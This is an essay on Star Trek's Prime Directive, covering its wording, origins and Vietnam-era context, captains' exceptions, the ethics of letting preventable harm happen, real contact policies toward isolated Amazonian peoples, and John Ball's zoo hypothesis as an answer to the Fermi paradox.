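# Star Trek's Prime Directive: non-interference ethics and the zoo hypothesis

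## What the Prime Directive forbids and how it changed across Star Trek

The Prime Directive, formally Starfleet General Order 1, is a rule in *Star Trek*, the American science-fiction franchise that began as a television series on NBC in 1966. It forbids the crews of Starfleet, the exploring and military fleet of a future union of worlds called the United Federation of Planets, from interfering with the development of other civilizations, especially less advanced ones. A crew that finds a planet of farmers may watch them in secret but may not land openly, give them medicine or machines, take a side in their wars, or let them learn that other inhabited worlds exist, even with good intentions. Many episodes are about the rule, usually because a captain wants to break it. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested that aliens might be treating Earth in much the same way.

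### The wording

For half a century, viewers heard only paraphrases of the Prime Directive. A full text of two sections first appeared on screen in "First Con-tact", an episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy* released on 13 January 2022 (some accounts give 2021, the year the series began). The *Prime Directive* entry in Memory Alpha, the franchise's main fan-written encyclopedia, traces the wording to an earlier reference book, *Star Trek: Federation – The First 150 Years*.

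Section 1 covers any civilization that has not reached a "commensurate level of technological and/or societal development", as defined in an unseen appendix. A crew visiting such a civilization must not reveal who they are or why they have come. They must not mention space, other worlds or more advanced societies, or interfere with the planet's social, cultural or technological development. Under a fourth clause, Section 2 applies instead if the society has already encountered these ideas.

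Section 2 therefore covers two groups: peoples who have reached the threshold, and peoples below it who already know. Starfleet may contact them, but the crew must first study the society's traditions, laws and culture, must keep within its restrictions while conducting diplomacy, and must still not interfere in its social development. The ban on affecting technology is gone, so on a literal reading Starfleet may trade technology with an equal but may not interfere in its politics. Section 2 applies regardless of who exposed the society, so if a crew accidentally reveals itself to a Bronze Age village, it breaks Section 1, and Section 1 then no longer applies to that village.

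In Den of Geek's *Star Trek*, an article on the directive, *Strange New Worlds* writer Robin Wasserman separates respect for another society's customs, however repugnant, from the protection of its "normal development" against unsettling knowledge or technology. Visitors can respect a people's customs without hiding from them, but protecting them from knowledge means deciding for them what they may know.

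The game publisher FASA wrote a rival text for its *Star Trek* role-playing game, and a prop maker reused it, lightly edited, for the film *Star Trek Into Darkness* (2013). This version bases the rule on each species' "sacred" right to its normal cultural evolution. It requires crews to die rather than break the rule, unless they are correcting an earlier violation or an accidental contamination. The *Prodigy* text gives no reason for the rule and includes neither the duty to die nor the exception. Nearly sixty years of scripts are unlikely to follow one authoritative wording.

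### Stapledon, Coon and the first episodes

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) describes the principle without naming it. SF Encyclopedia's *Prime Directive* quotes a passage in which an advanced "Symbiotic race" leaves "pre-utopian" worlds to find their own way and hides from them "lest they should lose their independence of mind". Stapledon worried that merely knowing about superiors could harm a people, even if the superiors never intervened. This is close to Section 1's ban on mentioning other worlds, though the resemblance does not show that anyone at *Star Trek* took the idea from him. The name had also appeared in print before *Star Trek*, when Jack Williamson used it in 1947 for a command to robots with nearly the opposite effect.

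The Prime Directive first appeared on screen in "The Return of the Archons" (9 February 1967). Captain James T. Kirk of the starship *Enterprise* prepares to destroy a computer that rules a planet. When his first officer, Spock, reminds him of "our Prime Directive of non-interference", Kirk immediately makes the first exception, replying that the rule refers to "a living, growing culture". The rule was first defined in "Bread and Circuses" (15 March 1968), where the landing party recites the bans on identifying themselves, interfering and mentioning other worlds in almost the same words that *Prodigy* later used.

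Two weeks earlier, in "The Omega Glory" (1 March 1968), Kirk says a captain swears to "give his life, even his entire crew" before he violates the directive. He then arrests a fellow captain, Ronald Tracey, for fighting on one side of a local war with Starfleet weapons. The winners of that war revere a garbled copy of the United States Constitution, and Kirk explains to them what it means. When Spock asks whether this was also a violation, Kirk dismisses the question, saying, "We merely showed them the meaning of what they were fighting for."

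Most accounts credit the rule to Gene L. Coon, who produced the show for much of its first two seasons. The historian Nicholas Evan Sarantakes (2005) agrees in *Cold War Pop Culture and the Image of U.S. Foreign Policy*. He worked from the production files, but on this point he cites only an episode and a memoir by William Shatner, who played Kirk. SlashFilm's *General Order One* names Coon as the writer of "Archons", but the screen credits list Gene Roddenberry, the creator of the series, for the story and Boris Sobelman for the script. Coon rewrote many scripts, so he may well have added the line. But Roddenberry's 1965 draft of "The Omega Glory" already had a similar rule, called "Regulation One". Coon probably made the rule a fixture of the show, though it is less certain who thought of it first.

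### The Vietnam reading

The directive appeared while the United States was escalating its war in Vietnam, and critics often treat it as a comment on that war. In an August 2021 column, the economist Yanis Varoufakis called it a "direct, though well-camouflaged, ideological challenge" to American policy and thought there could be little doubt that it was intentional. He bases his argument on dates and plots, and cites no memo or interview.

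Two people who worked on the show recalled using it to criticize the Vietnam War, though neither was speaking of the Prime Directive. In Smithsonian magazine's *An Oral History of "Star Trek"* (2016), Roddenberry says he wanted to "make some comments against Vietnam" and to address sex, religion and politics, and that setting stories on other planets let him get past the censors. John Meredyth Lucas, a writer and later producer on the series, also remembered "our anti-Vietnam stories". But two months after "Archons", the same staff put out "The City on the Edge of Forever", in which a pacifist has to die because her peace movement would let Nazi Germany win the Second World War. In *Star Trek in the Vietnam Era*, H. Bruce Franklin (1994) says he asked the producer Robert Justman whether they had the movement against the Vietnam War in mind. "Of course we did," Justman said.

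The best test is "A Private Little War" (2 February 1968), because it applies the rule to an allegory of the Vietnam War and the episode's paperwork survives. Kirk returns to a planet that he knew thirteen years earlier as a kind of Eden. He finds the villagers hunting the Hill People with flintlock guns that the villagers could not yet have invented. The Klingons, the Federation's rivals and the show's stand-in for the Soviet Union, have been secretly arming the villagers. Kirk decides to give the Hill People the same guns. Leonard McCoy, the ship's doctor, protests that Kirk is condemning the planet to endless war. Kirk reminds him of the twentieth century's "brush wars on the Asian continent" and defends a balance of power as the only game "that preserves both sides". At the end he orders a hundred flintlocks and calls them serpents for the garden.

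Sarantakes traces the script to an outline that Don Ingalls, an old police colleague of Roddenberry's, submitted in the spring of 1967. It attacked the American case for the Vietnam War, and its Kirk arms the planet because those are his orders. Justman complained that this made the captain "behave like a schmuck". Coon conceded to Ingalls that "quite technically we are meddling", but he wanted Kirk to give a reasoned defense. He suggested following "the Johnsonian line", meaning President Lyndon Johnson's position, since a serving officer has to follow his government's line. Roddenberry wrote that if Ingalls's point was to leave simpler societies alone, it could not be a Vietnam theme, because the stakes there were "much more important and powerful than a charitable attitude towards simpler people". He rewrote the script himself, and Ingalls took his name off it.

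These memos fit poorly with Varoufakis's view. The producer whom most accounts credit with the rule wanted Kirk to make the president's argument, and the show's creator thought non-interference was too small a theme for Vietnam.

Franklin and Sarantakes disagree about whether the show's view of the Vietnam War changed. Franklin reads "A Private Little War" as close to official policy and sees a change of heart a month later in "The Omega Glory", where endless war between "Yangs" (Yankees) and "Kohms" (Communists) has wrecked a civilization. But "The Omega Glory" began as a 1965 draft, so its place in the broadcast order is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind in 1968, although the script was heavily revised. Sarantakes argues that the staff meant to criticize American policy all along and that rewrites by many people obscured the message. Roddenberry did sign an antiwar advertisement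 in a science-fiction magazine dated March 1968, but Coon's letter is hard to reconcile with a consistent intent to criticize that policy. The directive was anti-colonial in spirit, as Sarantakes holds, and several of the people behind it opposed the war, but neither historian cites a document in which they connect the directive to the war.

### Exceptions and enforcement

Most viewers know the Prime Directive by a simple test based on warp drive, the franchise's faster-than-light engine. A civilization without warp drive is off limits, while one that has it may receive visitors. The test has exceptions. In "First Contact", an episode of *The Next Generation*, the *Enterprise* approaches a people just before their first warp flight, then leaves when they decide that their society is not ready. Starfleet must also stay out of the internal affairs of its equals, including a Klingon civil war.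 The directive does not bind ordinary Federation citizens, so in "Angel One" the crew cannot forcibly remove civilians who have upset a planet's politics.

The captain decides whether and how the rule applies, then justifies the decision in the ship's log. This discretion has led to many exceptions. Kirk's "living, growing" test permits interference wherever a society has stopped developing, which assumes that the captain can recognize development. The original writers made this assumption because, according to Sarantakes, they believed that every coherent society would mature into something like the modern United States. On that view, a society that had stopped changing had something wrong with it.

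The exception captains use most freely is that they may try to undo damage to a culture that someone has already contaminated. In "Patterns of Force", a Federation historian has set up a Nazi state on a planet because he thought it would be efficient, and Kirk helps to bring it down. In "A Private Little War", Kirk applies the same reasoning to damage done by a rival power. Later captains treat a call for help as an invitation, and in "Pen Pals" and "Homeward" the crew debates whether a dying planet is reason enough to act. The broadest exception protects the Federation's own way of life rather than the planet concerned. In the *Voyager* episode "The Omega Directive", a secret order suspends every other rule, including the Prime Directive, when a crew detects Omega molecules, an explosive substance that can make warp travel impossible across whole regions of space.

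Violating the Prime Directive can officially bring anything from a reprimand to a court martial, but in practice the rule works mainly as a duty to give reasons. Memory Alpha lists few officers who were severely punished. Tracey was arrested. Miles O'Brien of *Deep Space Nine* received a reprimand for helping a hunted alien escape, but his commander had told the security chief to pursue him at a leisurely pace. *Voyager*'s Tom Paris lost his rank and spent thirty days in a cell after he tried to sabotage a refinery to save a planet's ocean, but the charges were insubordination and recklessness. In "The Drumhead", an admiral accuses Jean-Luc Picard, captain of the *Enterprise* in *The Next Generation*, of nine violations in three and a half years. Picard replies that his reports explain each one, and he keeps his command.

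### From Kirk to Picard, and back to open breach

Kirk treated exceptions to the rule as permission to interfere. "We owe it to them to interfere," he says in "The Apple". *The Next Generation* (1987–1994) made non-interference the default. Picard defends the rule as a philosophy that history has confirmed, and in "Homeward" he is ready to let a people die rather than break it. The change is clearest in "Too Short a Season" (1988), which revisits Kirk's policy from "A Private Little War". An elderly admiral, Mark Jameson, confesses that as a young captain he gave weapons to one faction to free some hostages, then armed its rivals equally to keep the balance. Forty years of civil war followed, and Jameson falsified his records to hide what he had done. The episode's writers knew how the Vietnam War had ended. Because the story is fiction, it shows their judgment of balance-of-power thinking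 but is not evidence of whether such thinking works.

The stricter reading of the Prime Directive also covered more societies, including spacefaring ones. In "The Outcast" Picard will not rescue a person whose own spacefaring people are about to "cure" her of having a gender. Kathryn Janeway, the captain in *Voyager*, forbids her engineer to help a race of robots reproduce, reasoning that extinction is often the natural end of evolution. She says elsewhere that officers of Kirk's day were "a little slower to invoke the Prime Directive", though she admits to having bent it herself. *Enterprise* (2001–2005) is set before the rule existed. Its captain adopts the caution of the Vulcans, Spock's people, and in "Dear Doctor" he predicts that humans will one day need a doctrine of their own.

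Recent series have returned to open rule-breaking. In the first episode of *Strange New Worlds* (2022), set some years before Kirk's command, Captain Christopher Pike visits a planet whose people have built a terrible weapon after observing a Starfleet battle. "Screw General Order 1," Pike says. He shows them his ship and urges them to choose peace. They do, and their scientists turn from weapons to starships, according to StarTrek.com's *Strange New Worlds 101*. The Federation cannot charge Pike because the battle is classified, so it tightens the rule instead and begins calling it the Prime Directive.

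In "Lift Us Where Suffering Cannot Reach", Pike finds a society whose comfort depends on torturing a child to death. He wants to intervene but leaves it as it is. Bill Wolkoff, who wrote the episode with Wasserman, told Den of Geek that storming in would have shown "that we really are colonizers no matter what we claim". In the second season of *Prodigy* (2024), by contrast, Janeway, now an admiral, does intervene. She first sends only people outside Starfleet to a planet on the edge of civil war and promises to disavow them, but she ends up leading a rescue and joining the fight against the planet's tyrant. In another timeline, Starfleet had obeyed the rule and stayed out, the war had ruined the planet, and the survivors blamed the Federation.

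The assumptions behind the rule have also changed. Una McCormack, who has written *Star Trek* novels set in every era, told Den of Geek that the early talk of civilizations becoming "mature" enough for contact has faded but not disappeared. Wasserman calls that way of thinking paternalistic.

"Four-and-a-Half Vulcans", a 2025 *Strange New Worlds* comedy and the latest episode in Memory Alpha's list as of March 2026, adds another exception without changing the text of General Order 1. Under this "Prime loophole", members of a species that openly contacted a pre-warp world before joining the Federation may keep visiting it, provided they never mention the Federation. The Vulcans had done this on the planet Tezaar, where the power system they supplied is close to exploding. Since only Vulcans may go, four of the *Enterprise*'s crew take a serum that turns them into Vulcans and repair the system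 with Spock.

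## Whether it can be right to let preventable harm happen

The hardest *Star Trek* episodes about the Prime Directive concern preventable harm, meaning harm that an observer did not cause but could stop without unacceptable sacrifice. A starship can often end a plague or steady a planet's crust within days, yet the rule may require its crew to leave. Characters and critics defend this restraint by citing the record of past interference, a society's right to direct itself, and the danger of letting the powerful judge their own motives.

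### The case for staying out

Picard argues from history in "Symbiosis", a *Next Generation* episode from April 1988. The *Enterprise* answers a distress call from a freighter belonging to the Ornarans, who believe they all carry a deadly plague. They buy their medicine from a neighboring planet, Brekka, which has no other industry. The ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, discovers that the plague died out long ago and that the medicine is an addictive narcotic. The Brekkians know this. Crusher wants to help the Ornarans, but Picard refuses. "History has proven again and again", he tells her, that when humans interfere with a less developed civilization, "the results are invariably disastrous".

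Picard's argument assumes that interference by a stronger society does more harm than good, and that nobody can pick out the exceptions in advance. If both are true, a captain who never interferes will do better than one who chooses cases. His claim that interference is "invariably" disastrous is too strong, since a single success refutes it, but the argument could still work with "usually". The bigger problem is that Picard never says what he is comparing the disasters with. An intervention can go badly and still leave people better off than they would have been without it.

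The end of the episode also makes it hard to say what counts as interference, because Picard decides the future of two societies by declining to act. He had agreed to supply parts for the Ornarans' failing freighters, but once he learns about the drug he withholds them, citing the Prime Directive. He knows that the trade will stop when the ships do. A whole planet will then go through withdrawal without treatment.

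The argument from self-direction appeals to a society's right to work out its own institutions and beliefs, mistakes included, and does not depend on results. It adds that a vastly stronger visitor displaces that process even by giving advice, because the advice is so hard to refuse. But people with this right may also ask for help, and refusing them in the name of self-direction overrides the choice that the right protects. Members of a society also disagree with one another, so in practice protecting "the society's" decisions often means protecting its rulers' decisions.

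Varoufakis admires the rule as a rebuke to well-meant imperialism, which suggests an argument from distrust. Powerful intruders usually believe they are helping, but their belief is poor evidence that they are, so a rule fixed in advance is safer than the judgment of the people on the spot. However, selfish motives can also favor doing nothing, because staying out takes little effort, carries little risk for the crew, and looks principled. A rule that only blocks action therefore makes it easier for a crew to mistake self-interest for principle, even as it guards against false confidence that intervening will help.

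### Dying planets and a withheld cure

In "Pen Pals" (1989), the android officer Data picks up a weak radio signal from Drema IV, a planet that geological stresses are about to tear apart. He talks with Sarjenka, the child who sent it, for eight weeks before he tells Picard. The senior officers then debate what to do. Keith DeCandido, who reviewed the series for Tor.com, calls the scene quite possibly the best discussion of the Prime Directive in any episode.

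Worf, the security chief, says that the rule is absolute. Katherine Pulaski, the ship's doctor, calls this "callous, and even a little cowardly", according to Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals (episode)*. The first officer, William Riker, suggests that interfering with a cosmic plan would be hubris. Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, replies that the crew's presence could be part of the plan. Fate therefore can't guide their decision, because they could call any choice fated.

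Picard then asks the officers who want a rescue whether, if they would save millions from an earthquake, they would also stop an epidemic, a war, or a government that enslaves its people. They become less sure, and he says that the rule exists partly to keep emotion from overwhelming their judgment. He has a point about wars, where rescuers have to take a side, but doubts about overthrowing a government are no reason to hesitate to save people from an earthquake.

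Picard decides to leave, then hears Sarjenka begging for help and changes his mind. "Your whisper from the dark has now become a plea," he tells Data, and the crew saves the planet. On the self-direction argument, a request matters because it shows that the help is not an imposition. But a child with a transmitter can hardly speak for a planet, and the Dremans' need was just as great a minute earlier, so the plea mostly made them harder to ignore.

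In "Homeward" (1994), the people of Boraal II have no radio, and their atmosphere will be gone in 38 hours. Nikolai Rozhenko, a Federation observer and Worf's foster brother, asks to shield one village, and Picard refuses. According to Memory Alpha, Crusher asks, "But aren't we interfering either way?" and argues that doing nothing would be a conscious decision to let the Boraalans die. Picard asks the crew to honor the lives they cannot save, although they could save some of the Boraalans.

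Meanwhile, Rozhenko has hidden the villagers in a holodeck, a room that simulates landscapes, so that the ship can move them to a new planet without their knowing. One of them, the chronicler Vorin, wanders out and learns the truth. He can neither tell his people nor keep the secret from them, and he kills himself. The others settle safely on the new planet.

In DeCandido's view, the episode "turns our theoretical heroes into murderers". That goes too far, because the crew did not destroy the atmosphere, and causing a death is ordinarily worse than failing to prevent one. But the distinction matters little when the rescuers are already in orbit, would sacrifice little by helping, and are the only ones who can help. Zack Handlen of the A.V. Club defended the crew, arguing that nobody can foresee the long-term consequences of playing God. But on Boraal, the crew could see that the inhabitants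 would die without help. The episode's main warning about interference is Vorin's suicide, yet he would also have died under Picard's decision not to intervene.

Letting a people die out could respect their autonomy if they had chosen it, for example if they knew all the facts and would rather die at home than live as refugees. But nobody asked the Boraalans, and the rule forbids asking. Memory Alpha's *Non interference protocol* lists rescue from natural disasters among the forbidden acts, even where extinction will follow, unless the society has warp technology and has formally requested aid. A people without telescopes or starships cannot meet those conditions. Extinction also ends every later choice, so a right to self-direction is an odd reason to allow it.

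In "Dear Doctor", a 2002 episode of *Enterprise*, the Valakians know about other worlds and have consented to interference by asking for help with a disease that killed more than 12 million of them in a year. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds that the cause is genetic and that the Valakians will be extinct within two centuries. He develops a cure, then persuades Captain Jonathan Archer to withhold it and give the Valakians only medicine for the symptoms. The Menk, a second people on the planet, are immune and seem to be on the verge of an intellectual awakening. Phlox thinks a cure would interfere with evolution.

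The futurist George Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, compares non-interference to refusing to treat cystic fibrosis. He accuses the Prime Directive's defenders of the naturalistic fallacy, inferring that something is good because it is natural, and describes the "natural course" of things as "cruel, indifferent and unconscious processes". He also sees social Darwinism in the rule, because it lets the Federation make contact only with societies that survive long enough to build starships.

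Dvorsky is right that evolution has no destination, so no species is due to replace another. "Natural development" sounds weightier than it is because the phrase can mean either development without outsiders or healthy development, and people confuse the two. Human societies have always borrowed from their neighbors, and few people value a vaccine less because a foreigner invented it.

A better defense of Phlox's decision is based on justice instead of nature. The Menk are subordinate to the Valakians, and a cure might keep them that way. But this would support bargaining over the treatment of the Menk far better than it supports letting millions of Valakians die. Archer says that he "didn't come out here to play God", but by withholding the cure he still chooses which of the two peoples will inherit the planet.

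Dvorsky's own proposal is less convincing. He wants the Federation to keep trying to raise less advanced societies to its own level until it finds a method that works, but the failed attempts would harm the people they were tried on. A healthy society could lose almost everything this way, unlike a doomed one, which has little to lose from a clumsy rescue.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They score a society's future from 0, meaning extinction, with 100 for a healthy society left as it is.

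| Case | Score if left alone | Possible results of interfering | Average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy society, offered new technology | 100 | 70% chance of 120, 30% chance of 20 | 90 | Abstain |
| Doomed society, offered a rescue | 0 | 10% chance of 100, 60% chance of 20, 30% chance of 0 | 22 | Act |

The averages weight each result by its probability. The technology will probably work, but its average is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, which is less than 100, so the risk is not worth taking. The rescue is worth trying even though it will probably go poorly, because the alternative is so much worse: the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 22, which is more than 0. Picard's generalization about disastrous results could be true of both cases, but it would be enough to decide only the first.

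A defender of the strict rule can reply that captains will easily misjudge which case they face. On the same numbers, offering technology is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. A captain who is slightly too optimistic, and puts the chance at 85% when it is really 70%, will interfere in the mistaken belief that the calculation justifies it.

Optimism matters less in the rescue, since no result in the table is worse than extinction, and the danger is a false alarm. Suppose the rescue means moving everyone to another planet, and would leave a society with an average of 22 points whether it was doomed or healthy. A captain then gains 22 points if the doom is real and loses 78 if it is not, so he should act only if he is more than 78% sure that it is real. He can be that sure when instruments measure the atmosphere draining away, but rarely when he judges, as Kirk does, that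 a culture has stopped growing.

This reply therefore supports narrow exceptions better than none at all. Starfleet could limit them to threats that other people can check, and require a second opinion when there is time. The philosopher Kevin Decker, in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?*, instead suggests that experienced officers might weigh the consequences each time, while junior ones treat the rule as absolute. But self-interest can distort an experienced officer's judgment too. Tracey, the seasoned captain whom Kirk arrested in "The Omega Glory", had convinced himself that he was about to give humanity longer life.

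In *On a Wagon Train to Afghanistan*, the legal scholar Richard Peltz (2003) concludes that violation is inherent in the Prime Directive, that it is an aspiration and not a rule of law, and that a product of utopian fiction can never be fully realized on Earth. Applying it to the conflict between the West and the Islamic world at the time, he finds that it should not flatly prohibit Western involvement. Treating the Directive as an aspiration describes the captains' behavior well. As advice, it loses much of what the argument from distrust was meant to secure, because an aspiration will not stop a confident captain with a good excuse. It can at most put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere.

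### Withholding knowledge

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing people's choices for what one takes to be their own good. It does not require force. People cannot object to a crew that hides from them, because they do not know it is there. Overthinking It's *The Dark Knight Patronizes* (2012) criticizes the Prime Directive for assuming that less advanced peoples will put new technology to the worst possible use, and for making the heroes hide and lie to do the right thing.

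Janet Stemwedel, who writes about ethics and science, examined the rule in *Forbes*. By Decker's account, she considered autonomy and consequences and concluded that the rule is valuable as long as it allows exceptions. She also asked how it fares "as a general approach to the ethics of sharing a universe". Sharing suggests reciprocity, but the Prime Directive offers very little, since Starfleet studies people who cannot study it in return and does not answer to them. Decker would treat the rule as a way for very different cultures to share a common resource, with exceptions, and would drop the idea that it protects the weak from themselves.

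One serious defense of secrecy is that disclosure is irreversible, while a people who haven't been told about aliens can still be told later. Nobody can ask them whether they want to know without telling them. In the episode "First Contact" (1991), the crew tries to get around this by asking a few local leaders. Picard and Troi reveal themselves to Mirasta Yale, the scientist in charge of the Malcorians' warp program, and then to the planet's chancellor, Durken. Durken decides to send the *Enterprise* away and slow the program, and Yale leaves with the ship.

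Durken is better placed than Picard to make this decision, since he knows the society and has to live in it. But the other Malcorians still have no say, and a head of government has his own reasons to suppress news that might weaken his authority. In "Pen Pals", Picard consults no such leader. After the rescue he has Pulaski erase Sarjenka's memory of the *Enterprise*, even though asking for help was the only choice she got to make in the episode.

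### Isolated peoples of the Amazon

The isolated Indigenous peoples of South America are among the closest real cases for checking Picard's appeal to history. More than 50 such societies live in and around the Amazon with little or no outside contact. Epidemics after contact have killed many people. The Nambikwara of Brazil lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956, according to figures that *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reproduces.

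Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. On average an epidemic killed 25% of the population in a year, and the worst killed 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three quarters of the cases. The death rate fell over time. Their statistical model estimates 24% for a contact in 1963 and predicts 10% for one in 2015. Every recorded epidemic after 2000 killed fewer than 5%, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis outbreaks, which kill few people anyway.

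Care made a great difference to survival. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay, and one person died. A missionary family stayed with another Ache group of 35, and nobody died. Other missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within weeks of the missionaries going on leave.

Picard's claim that interference is "invariably disastrous" is therefore false, although it often is disastrous. The evidence bears on only part of his claim, because these people died of infections, not of unsettling ideas. A crew that could prevent infection would remove the best-documented danger, but contact might still harm the culture. The Yora deaths also suggest that half-hearted help can be deadly, which is a reason for a captain not to solve a problem and then leave.

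In the June 2015 *Science* editorial *Protecting isolated tribes*, Walker and Hill urged governments to replace "leave them alone" policies with planned contact. The plan required translators and health workers who would commit to staying on site, as Amazon Watch notes in its critical reply. Walker and Hill's case depends on the fact that, without planned contact, loggers, miners and drug traffickers still reach isolated peoples and bring no doctors.

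The anthropologists later tried to measure how these groups were faring. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. Only one group, of about 400 people, was both large and growing. The researchers estimated that the other seven had fewer than 120 people each. They recommend contact where a group is not growing and a well-organized team is available, and continued isolation where it is growing. If a group refuses peaceful contact, the researchers want governments to protect its land instead.

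Garden size is an indirect measure of population, so a group that turns to hunting will seem to shrink. A small, stable population is also not necessarily dying out. The paper also reports that people interviewed after contact agreed that fear had kept them isolated, but those interviews leave out everyone who died and everyone who still stays away.

Defenders of no-contact policies doubted that governments would carry out the plan as written. *Isolated tribes* (2015), a reply printed in *Science* that August, called a flawless controlled contact implausible and warned that oil companies, loggers and governments would co-opt the process to reach the resources on these peoples' land. *A Dangerous Controversy*, by Survival International, a London group that campaigns for Indigenous peoples, points out that forced contact was official policy in Brazil for decades, with deadly results. It adds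 that Walker and Hill's own examples of contact left many people dead, which is true of the Yora but not of the two Ache groups. The warning about vested interests applies the argument from distrust to real companies instead of starship captains. It is harder to answer, because good medicine does not restrain a government that wants the timber.

Brazil still does not seek contact, though it has made exceptions in emergencies. In June and July 2026, its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, spent 60 days marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the isolated Kawahiva, according to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026). Peru's government, by contrast, blocked a proposal to protect the territory of the Mashco Piro, who number around 750 and may be the largest uncontacted group in the world, Heath reported in November in *Peruvian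 government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (2026).

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá came out of the forest near a government post in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and carried them back into the forest, according to Survival International's account in ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Their reason is uncertain, but Rao (2026), in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*, considers habitat destruction the likely cause. The government had set up a crisis room by the next day, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026), and it sent health workers to the area.

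Brazil's Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said its policy is to protect the Awá's right to remain isolated and to decide whether to have relations with outsiders. It added that a brief encounter does not mean they have chosen permanent contact. The Prime Directive gives the people it protects much less choice. The Awá know that outsiders exist and can choose to approach them, and they could take the yams and go home.

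## Non-interference as an explanation for the absence of aliens

John Ball's zoo hypothesis of 1973 is that aliens know of Earth and deliberately hide from it. If so, humanity as a whole may have less choice about contact than the Awá do. Ball offered the hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the tension between reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them.

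### The Fermi paradox

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. The average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 7 billion years old, while Earth is 4.5 billion. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, other technological species should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years.

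A spacefaring species would have had ample time to spread through the Galaxy. Wright, Mullan and colleagues calculate in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) that such a species would need less than a billion years to colonize it. The mathematician Martin Barlow estimates in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012) that robots that copy themselves and travel at 1% of the speed of light could explore it in about 10 million years. Yet nobody has found an alien signal, probe or ruin, and no aliens took over Earth before humans evolved.

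The paradox depends on the expectation that intelligent life is common, which is its weak point. Earth is the only known example, and a single example cannot show how often life begins or how often it leads to technology. If the odds are low enough, the absence of aliens is not a paradox.

### Ball's proposal

In *The Zoo Hypothesis*, Ball (1973) supposed that intelligent life may be "almost ubiquitous" and that aliens "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He compared this to the wildlife sanctuaries where humans let other species develop with little interference. He considered only the most advanced civilizations because they would be "in some sense, in control of the universe" (quoted in Felton, 2023).

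The comparison with *Star Trek* comes from later writers. Shostak (2019), in *'Zoo hypothesis' may explain why we haven't seen any space aliens*, writes that Ball's idea "sounds something like" the Prime Directive, and Felton also compares the two. Neither suggests that Ball got the idea from the series.

Ball (1985) later sorted the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. In the first, there are no other civilizations. In the next three, other civilizations are primitive, are at about the human level, or want to talk but cannot attract our attention. In the fifth, they know about humans and do not care. The zoo hypothesis covers the sixth category, in which a few alien scientists discreetly study us, and the seventh, in which the study is detailed but still inconspicuous. In the last three, aliens occasionally dabble in human affairs,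 Earth is an experiment in their laboratory, or a supernatural god exists.

Ball thought his fellow radio astronomers, who mostly favored the second to fourth categories, vastly underestimated what aliens could do. He considered the last three categories outside science, because no experimental result can be trusted if someone may be tampering with human affairs. He also thought a mixture of categories was likely, with one civilization watching closely while another knows nothing of Earth.

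### Motives for staying hidden

In the Prime Directive variant, aliens keep away to protect a young culture, either because it has a right to its own course or because contact would damage it. Shostak reads Ball this way and says that humans would be worthy of protection "the way endangered eels are". The scientist and novelist David Brin discussed similar quarantines in 1983. In one, according to Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), observers wait until a species is mature enough to join a galactic club. Observers with that motive should eventually make contact.

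Ball saw little danger that aliens would destroy human culture. He argued in 1985 that cultures destroy each other when they are close enough in development to exchange ideas, and that the Galaxy may hold no civilization that close to ours. He worried more about losing the pleasure of discovery and wrote, "Being a perpetual pupil is not to my liking." He also quoted Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who wrote in 1977 that complete contact with a superior civilization "would abort [our] further development".

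Curious watchers would also have a selfish reason to hide, because they could learn nothing new from a culture that had copied all its answers from them. They might therefore never make contact, however mature humans became.

Aliens experimenting on Earth would have a similar reason to hide, since subjects who know about an experiment may behave differently. But they could still interfere, for example by causing an ice age or a war to see what happened. The "Petri-dish" idea, as Ball called it, therefore explains why aliens would hide without assuming that they are committed to non-interference.

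Indifference is a simpler explanation, and Ball considered it likely but unpopular because people want to feel important. It explains the lack of contact but not the lack of visible signs, since a civilization that doesn't care about humans has no reason to conceal its radio traffic or the heat from its industry. In one simulated galaxy in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), a dominant civilization left a small one alone, which the paper counts as support for the zoo hypothesis. But the dominant civilization had stopped expanding because its planets had used up their attempts at colonization or had no suitable worlds within reach, not because it had chosen to hide.

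### Why everyone would have to agree

A single message or spacecraft would end the secrecy, so the hypothesis requires every civilization able to reach Earth to choose, or be made, to leave it alone. The astronomer Duncan Forgan calls this requirement uniformity of motive in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011).

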